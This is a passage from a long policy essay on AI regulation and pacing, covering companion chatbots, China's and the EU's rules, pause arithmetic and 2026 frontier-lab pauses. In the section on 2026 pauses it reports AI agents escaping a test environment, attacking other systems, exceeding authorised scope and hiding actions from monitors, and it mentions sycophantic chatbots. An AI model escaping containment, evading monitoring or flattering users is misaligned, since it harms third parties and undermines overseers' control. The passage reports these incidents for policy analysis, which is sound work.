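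It is hard to find evidence that OpenAI's embarrassment made other companies' chatbots less flattering. Friendliness and flattery are different traits, but the rise in relationship-seeking that Kirk and colleagues measured doesn't suggest that the industry was becoming more reserved.

### Companion chatbots and minors

Character.AI is an American company whose users create and talk to AI characters. Families sued it, alleging that its chatbots had harmed their children and, in some cases, contributed to a child's suicide. On 29 October 2025, the company announced that it would bar people under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) reports a 25 November deadline and mentions growing pressure from lawmakers as well as the lawsuits.

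This was a large change for a company whose main product was open-ended conversation, and it went further than the law required. Earlier that month, California had passed SB 243, the first US state law to deal in detail with companion chatbots. The law, which took effect at the start of 2026, doesn't ban minors from using them. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill that might have kept many minors off such services.

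The age limit's effectiveness depends on whether the company can tell who is under 18. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about this the next day. Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, also warned in KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* that making young people detach from a companion too quickly might put them at risk of self-harm or suicide.

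Other companies also began to offer minors a different product, but fewer adopted Character.AI's particular solution. Meta announced in January 2026 that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version. OpenAI still lets teenagers talk to ChatGPT, but it may restrict content such as romantic roleplay and depictions of self-harm when it thinks a user is probably under 18.

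Some American states have also passed laws on AI companions. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* describes a New York law that focuses on detecting suicidal thoughts and reminding users that they are talking to a computer. Laws in Oregon and Washington take effect on 1 January 2027. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they evaluate the safety of their AI companions. Nearly a year later, the inquiry had produced no rule, settlement or enforcement action.

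None of this establishes that teenagers are better off. A teenager who leaves Character.AI may talk to friends instead, give a false age, or find a less careful app, and the company's announcement doesn't show how many do each. Losing access may also do harm. Just Security cites a study in the medical journal JAMA in which nearly one in five American adolescents and young adults had asked chatbots for mental health advice, and 92% of them had found it helpful. Users' reports that advice helped are weaker evidence than recovery, but they are a reason not to count every teenager who leaves as a success.

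### China's rule on human-like AI

China went further than any American state. Its internet regulator and four other agencies issued a rule on human-like AI services on 10 April 2026, and it took effect on 15 July. The rule covers services that both imitate a person's personality and way of communicating and maintain an emotional relationship with the user. It exempts ordinary customer service, research tools and work assistants. Readers can use Just Security's account to compare the rule with California's.

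| | California's SB 243 | China's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder to take a break | Every three hours, for users the company knows are minors | After two hours of continuous use, for everyone |
| Virtual romantic partners for minors | No general ban, but safeguards against sexually explicit material | Banned |
| Emotional dependence among adults | No general duty | Companies must not design a service to induce it |
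| When the authorities step in | Mostly after a product is on the market | Before launch, with further checks as a service grows |

The Chinese rule doesn't ban companions for adults, but the country's two most popular AI apps withdrew the feature that let users create their own characters. The apps were ByteDance's Doubao, with about 345 million monthly users, and Alibaba's Qwen, with about 166 million. Tencent's Yuanbao had already done the same in June.

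The companies may have gone further than they had to because they didn't know what would satisfy the regulator. The government had not yet published detailed standards, Lv reported in *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features* (2026). The number of characters was another difficulty, since a user can turn even a homework helper into a confidant and no company can check millions of characters one by one. 虎嗅网's *字节阿里旗下豆包千问下架智能体 用户虚拟伴侣面临断连* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes withdrawal as the option with the lowest overall cost for apps of this size.

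ByteDance still offered companions elsewhere, though. It directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, a separate companion app that it also owns, where adults could use companions if they were willing to start again. Maoxiang has a mode for minors that leaves only four characters, all of them tutors. But under the app's privacy policy of July 2026, the company "may" check a user's age, and the mode otherwise depends largely on a child admitting to being a minor or a guardian turning it on.

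Many users weren't willing, because they could not transfer the Doubao characters' memory of past conversations. Li Linlin, 24, had exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend over two years. She told Fu (2026), in *‘I still miss him’*, that the replacement wasn't the same. Some users deleted the apps in protest, and others loaded their old chats into rival products to recreate their companions there. One woman in Ginger River Review's *Big Tech Pulled the Plug. They Downloaded Their Lovers* decided against this because she worried that a new model would contaminate the old conversations.

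The Chinese technology site TMTPost reported in July that smaller companies were competing for Doubao's departing users, and Just Security notes that smaller apps kept running after the deadline. If enough people move to them, the rule could shift companionship from large companies that regulators watch closely to small ones that they don't. But a service must undergo a new safety assessment if it grows to a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

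Developers can also turn to other markets. Many Chinese companies now build AI companions for customers abroad, who are more willing to pay. Some of these products contain material that would be illegal in China. A rule that applies to services for the Chinese public may therefore affect where a company sells its companions more than whether it makes them.

In the Chinese case, the rule is strict and the change in products is very visible, but there is hardly any evidence on outcomes. Some parents told reporters they were relieved, and some users grieved. Loneliness fell in Zhao and colleagues' trial, but most participants had used ChatGPT for practical tasks, so the result may not carry over to people who lose an AI partner of two years.

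### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is much broader than these rules, and its effects on products are harder to see. It bans a few practices, such as manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm. It sets duties for "high-risk" uses, including software that sorts job applicants or assesses borrowers, and separate duties for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks.

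Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 calculations, and the developer must then also assess and reduce the dangers, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

For the first year the European Commission could not enforce these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, test a model, order changes, and restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

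The EU amended the AI Act to delay its high-risk duties after companies and governments complained that the technical standards weren't ready. The duties were supposed to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring, and a year later for AI inside products that other safety laws already cover. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the new dates were 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. A job applicant whom an AI system rejects in 2026 will not yet have the protection these duties would add.

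So far, the Act has mostly changed what companies write down. The Commission published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 to help developers of general-purpose models comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several others signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety, and Meta refused. This is a kind of spread, since rival companies accepted similar commitments within weeks. But several signatories had already published their own safety frameworks, and signing the code doesn't show that any company built a different model.

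Still, unlike most of the other cases, the Act applies to every developer that sells in Europe, wherever it is based, and to each new model. If regulators enforce it seriously, its effect won't depend on people remembering the last scandal. But legislators can change it. They have delayed the high-risk duties for hiring by 16 months, which is longer than a generation of AI systems if a new one arrives about once a year.

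### Would the companies have changed anyway?

Some changes that follow a rule may have happened without it. Suppose, as an invented example, that ByteDance had already planned to remove user-made characters from Doubao in January 2027 to save money. The rule would then have brought the removal forward by less than six months. From January onwards it would have no effect on Doubao, although the feature would still be missing and people would still blame the rule.

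ByteDance and Alibaba had commercial reasons to stop. Their notices cited product or business adjustments. A Taiwanese news report, 聯合新聞網's *陸AI擬人化互動新規15日上路 豆包、千問AI代理同日下線*, cites analysis that idle chat with companions uses a lot of computation and brings in little money, while Alibaba was turning towards business customers. According to Huxiu, at most about 30% of people who try the less sexual kinds of companion come back the next day.

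AI companions also close without regulators' involvement. The game company miHoYo announced in August 2026 that it was shutting down an AI pianist less than a month after releasing it, as 石 (2026) reported in *上线未足月，米哈游AI陪伴产品官宣停服，此前AI猫娘关停*. A black cat chatbot from a company belonging to one of miHoYo's founders had closed in July. An industry analyst said that the pianist closed because it was not popular enough and that the new policy had nothing to do with it.

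Still, it would be a strange coincidence if the companies behind China's three best-known AI apps had all independently dropped the same feature within about a month of the deadline. Cost alone also doesn't explain why ByteDance kept Maoxiang open. Most plausibly, the rule determined the date and the separation into two apps, and weak profits made the companies more willing to comply.

It is hard to tell which pressure changed American companies' conduct, because several came at once. In the two months before Character.AI's announcement, the Federal Trade Commission opened its inquiry, California passed its law, and two senators introduced a bill to ban companions for minors, while the lawsuits continued. Any one of these might have been enough to prompt the announcement, or it might have taken a combination. The companies that followed may have been copying Character.AI or responding to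 the same lawsuits.

Where a change applies gives some evidence of what caused it. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT only in Italy, so the Italian order was clearly the reason. Character.AI's limit applied well beyond the United States. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, tells parents that the limit has applied there since 25 November 2025, which California's law can't have required. Perhaps the company wanted a single product for everyone, or perhaps the lawsuits worried it more than the statute did.

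OpenAI had good commercial reasons to withdraw the sycophantic update, which annoyed people, and it might have done so within weeks even if nobody had posted a screenshot. Public ridicule probably affected how quickly OpenAI withdrew the update more than whether it did. The return of GPT-4o in August is better evidence of public influence, because OpenAI had just chosen to remove that model and reversed its decision within days.

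A before-and-after comparison can also miss an effect, because companies often change a product before a rule begins. Tencent did this with Yuanbao, so comparing July with August would show no change. This set of cases, like the historical ones, is also biased toward well-known cases, because a campaign that a company ignores usually leaves no date around which to make a comparison.

The laws in Oregon and Washington could give researchers better evidence about teenagers, through a comparison like the one Kreitmeir and Raschky made for Italian programmers. If companies change their chatbots only in those two states, researchers could compare loneliness or hospital visits there and in states without such a law. That comparison would be impossible if companies changed their products everywhere at once, though more teenagers might benefit.

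### The parts of the trajectory these cases touch

Most of these changes affect how AI products are used, including who may talk to a companion, for how long, and whether a company may train on the conversation. Rules and pressure have made a real difference here, and some of it should outlast the current models, because an age limit or a privacy setting stays in place when a company swaps one model for another. A chatbot's personality doesn't carry over in the same way. OpenAI has to train each new model not to flatter people, and each time it will face the same temptation to please them.

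These cases have had less effect on the form AI products take. China's rule has encouraged companies to separate companions from general assistants, which could become a lasting division between two kinds of product, though the underlying models may be much the same. A general assistant can also become a companion without being designed as one, as GPT-4o did for many users.

These cases also show who controls AI products. People who loved GPT-4o or a character on Doubao could complain, copy their conversations and leave, but the companies could switch the services off. The Chinese and European rules give governments some of that power over companies. An order from the Commission to withdraw a frontier model from Europe would be the strongest use of it in any of these cases.

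In these cases, rules and public pressure caused only short, local delays. Italians waited four weeks for ChatGPT and other Europeans waited a few months for Bard, while developers went on building the next models. The order in which capabilities arrived didn't change, because regulators and users were reacting to products whose capabilities developers had already built. Changing the timing or order requires acting before a model is finished, and the people best placed to do that work at the company building it.

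## What happens when one AI company holds back

An AI company can choose not to train a model, interrupt its training, or withhold the finished model. But it controls only its own models. If the leading company holds back, its nearest rival keeps working, and the frontier advances again once that rival passes the level where the leader stopped.

### The arithmetic of a pause

If the leader pauses for *P* weeks and the follower's lag is *L* weeks, the frontier is late by whichever of the two is shorter:

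delay to the frontier = min(*P*, *L*)

If the rival is seven weeks behind the leader, a two-week pause by the leader delays the frontier by two weeks, but a six-month pause delays it by only seven. The longer pause sets the leader itself back 26 weeks, so it resumes 19 weeks behind its rival.

A company can delay the frontier only by as much as its lead, and each pause uses up some of that lead. After the two-week pause, the leader is only five weeks ahead, so further pauses can add at most five weeks to the delay. If the company that pauses wasn't leading, its pause doesn't delay the frontier at all.

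The formula assumes that rivals neither pause nor depend on the leader. Suppose instead that they have been copying it, and work a fraction *f* more slowly while it has nothing new to offer. The delay is then

min(*P*, *L* + *fP*)

If *f* is 0.2, the six-month pause delays the frontier by about 12 weeks instead of seven, and if *f* is 0.5, by 20 weeks. Nobody has measured *f*. It could be negative, because rivals may speed up if they win the leader's customers and hire researchers who are bored by the pause. If *f* is −0.1, the delay falls to about four weeks.

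### How far behind the next developer is

The best public figures on how long a model keeps the lead come from Epoch AI, a research institute that combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 had the highest score for almost a year after its release in March 2023, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models from then to June 2026, and they typically stayed on top for about seven weeks.

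The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* treats a model's time at the top as the time rivals needed to match it. This is only roughly right because Epoch counts models rather than companies. For example, GPT-5 lost the lead after 61 days to GPT-5 Pro, another OpenAI model. Counting OpenAI's own models makes its competitors' lag look shorter than it was.

Epoch's table of dates and scores allows a better estimate. For each leading model since August 2025, one can look up when a different company first released something with at least the same score:

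| Leading model | Released | First match from another company | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 103 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 70 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 84 |

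The median is 63 days, or nine weeks. The next leader, GPT-5.5 Pro, had still not been matched when the data ended in June, although Claude Fable 5 had come within 0.3 points after 47 days. Many of these differences are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, so nine weeks is hardly a better estimate than seven. By either estimate, a company acting alone can delay the frontier by about two months at most.

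Both figures also rely on release dates, but a company and its rival may each have an unreleased model much better than the one it sells. Outsiders can't measure the lag between those models, which is the lag that matters if companies use unreleased models to build the next ones.

If several companies pause together, *L* becomes the distance to the first developer that carries on. Epoch AI found that open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026, up slightly from its earlier estimate of three months. It also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

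| Who pauses for six months | Who carries on | Typical lag | Delay to the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| One leading company | Its nearest rival | 7 weeks | 7 weeks |
| All developers of closed models | Developers of open-weight models | 4 months | 4 months |
| All American companies | Chinese companies | 7 months | 6 months |

The estimated lag of open-weight models may be too low, because developers can tune a model to well-known public tests. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post that compares results on public and private tests, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test of reasoning about furniture assembly on which the gap was about seven months. If the true lag is seven or eight months, a six-month pause by all the closed developers would delay the frontier by the full six months.

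The number of companies that pause can matter more than how long each one waits. A leading company that pauses alone gains almost nothing by extending its pause from two months to six, but it might double or triple the delay by persuading its main rivals to join.

### Promises and pauses in 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, lists the safeguards the company's models need as they become more dangerous. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to pause if those safeguards weren't ready. Under the version that took effect on 24 February 2026, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

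The new condition makes sense if the purpose of a pause is to delay the frontier, because a company without a lead can't do that by stopping. But a pause can also prevent accidents. A company that can't control its model might cause one whether or not it is in the lead, and the old promise covered that case too.

By June, Anthropic was saying that the ability to slow AI development worldwide would "likely be a good thing", according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by To Vima. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark complained on CNN that he was driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake. In July, employees of frontier AI companies signed a public statement called "Pacing the Frontier". By 28 July it had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list posted by akrolsmir (2026).

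Then the companies started to hold things back:

| Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Outside tests of hacking ability, and its riskier training environments | Several weeks, announced on 31 August |
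| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October |
| OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | No end date announced in September |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January 2027 |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until it is better at detecting misuse |

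In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked other companies' systems. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the developer rewards its successes. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs and evaluations continued. According to OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra*, the largest run restarted ten days after the announcement. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, on 3 September.

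The safeguards OpenAI added may slow it down more than the pause did. OpenAI now monitors its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or evaluation. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the inference computing it covers, and the extra computing is needed for as long as the rule stays in place. In climate terms, the pause changed the starting point, and the monitoring is a small forcing on one company.

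OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, evidently didn't expect other AI companies to wait. He told reporters there was an urgent need to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI" (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

### Amodei's plan and the replies

Amodei's appeal of 12 September went further than either company's pauses. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

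1. Each frontier company gives independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition between them makes agreement legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

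Anthropic committed itself only to the first. That step doesn't slow anything by itself, but it affects whether the second can work. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a follower's binding promise to be careful lets the leader be careful too. Rivals can't bind themselves to a pause if they can secretly carry on, and an evaluator on site could notice if they did.

Amodei thought earlier calls for a pause, such as the 2023 open letter, made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to learn much from. Now, he argued, an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the danger if developers spent the time on alignment. No single company can provide nearly that much time. Even the table's six-month pause by every American company falls short.

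The replies were supportive but gave few details. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed on the need for pacing and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out that neither reply endorsed the whole plan.

Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A company that withholds a model can still use it to build the next one, so its research advances even though the public sees a pause. Rivals also can't train on the answers of a model they can't access. Withholding a release may therefore lengthen the leader's lead, while pausing research lets rivals catch up.

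OpenAI made a decision of this kind when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had dropped the planned release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The decision delayed customers' access, but it doesn't by itself show that OpenAI's research was delayed.

### What happened after October

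In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days to tighten security, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. It had teams of AI agents try to escape and repaired the weaknesses they found. It resumed training on 1 October but announced this only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

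OpenAI itself judged that the training was safe to resume. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study AI safety, published a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

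Anthropic's larger delay came at the end of November, when it moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. It will delay the start again if its security and alignment work isn't far enough along by then. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that no incident prompted the decision, and that the company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. Anthropic also transferred dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

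In February, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause when safeguards weren't ready, but in November it paused to improve them without being obliged to. A company's written policy is evidently a poor guide to what it will do, whether that policy is strict or loose. Anthropic's current managers and shareholders can also reverse the November decision. The company's shares, first listed earlier that month, were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, so there was at least no immediate sign that investors punished it for waiting.

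Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. By the formula, he is right if Anthropic was leading by at least six weeks, since the frontier would then be delayed by the full six weeks. If Anthropic was level with Google or OpenAI, the delay may not slow the frontier at all. Anthropic is also continuing small-scale research, so the run that starts in January can use what its researchers learn in the meantime, and the resulting model may be less than six weeks behind where it would have been.

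Meanwhile, Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's plan on a partisan website. If that is accurate, it is what one would expect from the arithmetic, although Google had probably planned the releases before its rivals held anything back.

### Whether the pauses slowed the frontier

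Epoch's index shows no slowdown so far. The leading model's score rose from 150.0 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 161.3 for GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, or about 16 points a year. Epoch's page on GPT-6 Astra, the first new leader known to have come out after OpenAI's August pause, lists a score of 167, so the rate since April is also about 16 points a year.

The index could hardly have detected any effect of the pauses, so this doesn't mean they had none. Epoch estimated in September that the frontier had been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a two-week pause amounts to about half a point of progress and a six-week pause to about 1.6 points, while the uncertainty range for GPT-5.5 Pro's score alone is 12 points wide. Epoch also revises old scores when it adds benchmarks, and Astra's 167 comes from a later edition than the other two scores.

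The timing doesn't fit either. OpenAI had already seen signs by 7 August that Astra might be exceptionally good at hacking, so most of the work on it must have come before the pause. Pretraining that starts in January instead of November will affect releases in 2027.

Even a long and precise series wouldn't show how the frontier would have advanced without the pauses. Amodei believes that AI progress has sped up drastically since about the summer of 2026 because AI now helps build AI. If so, an unchanged trend could hide an acceleration that the pauses partly offset. It could equally mean that progress didn't accelerate and the pauses didn't slow it. Researchers might learn more by comparing companies, as economists compare firms that face different fuel prices. They could check whether a company that pauses falls behind the others by as many weeks as it waited, or makes up the time with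 ideas and computers it saved.

### Leading by example

The calculation so far assumes that rivals ignore what the leader does. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, disputes this. He describes a "race to the top", in which a company that behaves well leads the others to follow by publishing its safety methods, informing the public about risks and attracting talented people. When recruits join because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

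One company could plausibly influence several this way, since skilled AI researchers are scarce and every laboratory wants them. But the evidence is a chief executive's recollection of his own strategy, and companies may be interested in a practice without ever adopting it. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that candidates who want to seem a good fit for Anthropic may name a practice they don't care much about. Rivals would then overestimate how much the practice helps with recruitment.

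His more serious objection is that the strategy works best for a leading company, and getting ahead pushes the others to move faster. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field, though it also gives Anthropic more power to raise other companies' standards. Nobody has measured the two effects, so it is unclear whether Anthropic has sped up or slowed down progress at the frontier.

AI companies have a mixed record of copying each other's safety commitments, and they can also copy exceptions to them. The best precedent is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic published in September 2023. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. All three companies still use such documents to decide what to test for and how to guard their models. The promise to stop regardless of what rivals do has fared worse. In April 2025, OpenAI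 revised its framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic made its own change ten months later.

Access for evaluators has spread faster. OpenAI promised it as soon as Anthropic did, and the White House accord of September recommended similar steps. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices, and Amodei says embedded evaluators have started work. Outsiders who reviewed OpenAI's systems found a monitoring gap that the company had missed, which shows why such access is useful. But that was a single pilot review, and Altman promised permanent, employee-like access, so OpenAI has kept only part of its commitment as far as the public can tell.

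No company has publicly tied the length of its pause to a rival's. OpenAI paused because of its own incidents, and Anthropic says it acted on its own initiative. Their pauses in August may have overlapped, but each company was being cautious separately, without an agreement, and the overlap gave neither a reason to wait longer than it would have alone.

Safety methods are probably the easiest thing for one AI company to pass on to others. If Anthropic publishes a better way to detect a model that is cheating on its tests, OpenAI can use it without becoming less competitive. Sharing a method doesn't slow the development of the most advanced AI, but it can shape later systems, and its influence can last even if the company that invented it falls behind.

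### A speed limit

Amodei's second essay also proposes a rule for every developer near the frontier. After finishing a model much more capable than its predecessors, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor because it interrupts the loop in which AI builds better AI. Anthropic is trying a voluntary 14-day version that exempts safety research.

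The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait almost laughable. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that AI needs six more generations once it can fully improve itself. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add up to 84 days, while waiting 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months, which is at least within the "extra year or two" that Amodei wanted in September.

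Even these totals are upper limits, because research doesn't stop during the wait. If AI help makes research *k* times as fast, then working without any AI for *W* days costs

*W* × (1 − 1/*k*)

days of progress at the usual speed. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. With *k* at 2, a 14-day wait costs at most seven days. It actually costs less, since only the newest model is off limits and the older ones can keep working. If *k* rose to 10, the cost could approach 13 days. The rule therefore does little now and more as AI takes over the research, which is presumably the point of a control rod.

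If Anthropic alone keeps waiting, it can delay the frontier by no more than its lead over rivals. If they are seven weeks behind, waiting longer than that would not delay the frontier any further. A law covering every American developer would remove that limit until Chinese companies caught up. The best argument for waiting voluntarily is that it shows legislators a company can operate under such a rule, since the delay itself is too short to matter much.

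Critics disagree about whether the rule is too weak or too strong. Häggström wants companies to stop rather than slow down. Brivael Le Pogam, a founder of the AI video company Argil, wrote on social media that Amodei had spent pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who would control it. He also fears that established companies would write rules only they could afford to follow. The Economic Innovation Group has a similar concern about attempts to favour AI that helps workers.

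### What forecasters assume

People who forecast AI rarely treat a pause by one company as important. In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which surveyed experts and superforecasters, who are people with good forecasting records. Assuming that artificial general intelligence arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. That three-year gap is more than twenty times as long as a seven-week delay.

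Those forecasts assume that AGI will arrive this century, but not that companies will keep racing until it does. They should already include some allowance for pauses and regulation, though nobody can tell from a median how large it is. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert underestimates AI progress by a lot.

The AI Futures Project, a research group that expects much faster progress, extrapolates from the length of the tasks AI can do on its own. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, estimates that this length doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. Such an extrapolation assumes that whatever has driven progress will continue, unless someone adds a slowdown. At that pace, a seven-week delay would make the tasks AI can handle on a given date about 23% shorter. A one-year delay would cut them to about a seventh of the length they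 would otherwise have reached, and a two-year delay to about a fiftieth. On this view, Amodei's extra year or two would be a very large change, while the most that one company can achieve would be a small one.

In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario the group published in April 2025, the leading American company slows down after finding signs that its AI is working against it. It keeps its lead because the President closes its American rivals' advanced AI projects and has most of their computers sold to the company, raising its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. A story can't show that this would work, but the scenario seems to rest on the view that a company would need a government's help to slow down without losing its lead.

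## State rivalry, export controls and agreements

A government can bind every developer in its territory at once, and sometimes developers abroad. Lundblad still doubts that any one government can easily change AI's long-run path, because he thinks AI has become central to rivalry between states. He could be wrong if AI isn't that central, or if a determined constituency can change AI's path despite the rivalry.

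### How the race entered American policy

In 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. American companies soon began to cite the Chinese threat, according to Transformer's 2026 investigation *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started a "Manhattan Project" for AGI and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that limits on facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. Two military contractors, Palantir and Scale AI, used the same argument to ask for more Pentagon spending on AI. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both companies won large contracts.

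Under President Biden, attention moved to chips. Transformer, citing WIRED, traces the key work on the October 2022 export controls to a few people who had overlapped at a think tank and a White House office. After ChatGPT's release, many officials came to believe that AGI could arrive soon and suddenly and that the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage. Armstrong and colleagues assume much the same in their race model.

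President Trump's officials kept the idea of a race but defined winning differently. Some of them rejected the idea that AGI was imminent. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said that winning meant the world running on American technology. On that view, selling American chips abroad helps the United States win, whereas on the earlier view it helps China catch up. Belief in a race therefore doesn't determine a government's policy, since two administrations drew nearly opposite conclusions from it.

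### Whether the rivalry is real

Transformer argues that the people who invoke the race have partly created it. China's main AI strategy doesn't mention AGI, and its latest five-year plan says only that the country will "explore development paths" towards it. The government has made no concerted effort to pool computing power, which a serious AGI project would probably require. The Chinese developer Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Chinese planners compare AI to electricity and the steam engine more than to a decisive weapon.

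Talk of a race could also start one. When the Trump administration published a plan that began by declaring a race for global dominance, a participant at a conference in Shanghai complained that the plan made things very hard for Chinese advocates of safety rules.

Transformer discloses that its main funder also funded two of the think tanks that, by its account, shaped Biden's strategy. Its criticism of them is more credible because it goes against its funder's interests. But published plans are weak evidence of what a government is doing in secret. A claim also isn't false just because a company profits from it, since Palantir would have lobbied for contracts whether or not China was a threat.

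There is a case that state rivalry over AI matters even without AGI. In *The Key To Winning The Global AI Race* (2023), Schneider and Mittelsteadt argued that the countries that spread a new technology most widely have grown faster and defined their era. If so, a China that treats AI like electricity is still a serious rival, because electricity made countries richer and stronger. Schneider and Mittelsteadt also noted that Xi Jinping had personally called for attention to general AI.

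These views can be reconciled. The idea of a sprint towards a single finish line may be largely American, but countries do compete for economic and military strength. The idea's origin also matters less once governments act on it. American chip controls gave China a reason to build its own chips, whatever it had planned before. By 2026, AI was probably a hinge in Lundblad's sense, partly because people had treated it as one for nine years.

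The story fits less well with the next step of his argument, that rivalry makes any single constituency weak. A few companies, researchers and officials changed a superpower's policy, and the rivalry helped them. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Rivalry worked against people who wanted to slow American companies down. When California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that it would let China take the lead. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, though he gave other reasons. Rivalry therefore strengthens those who want to speed up their own side or hold back the other, and weakens those who want their own side to show restraint.

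### What governments had already built

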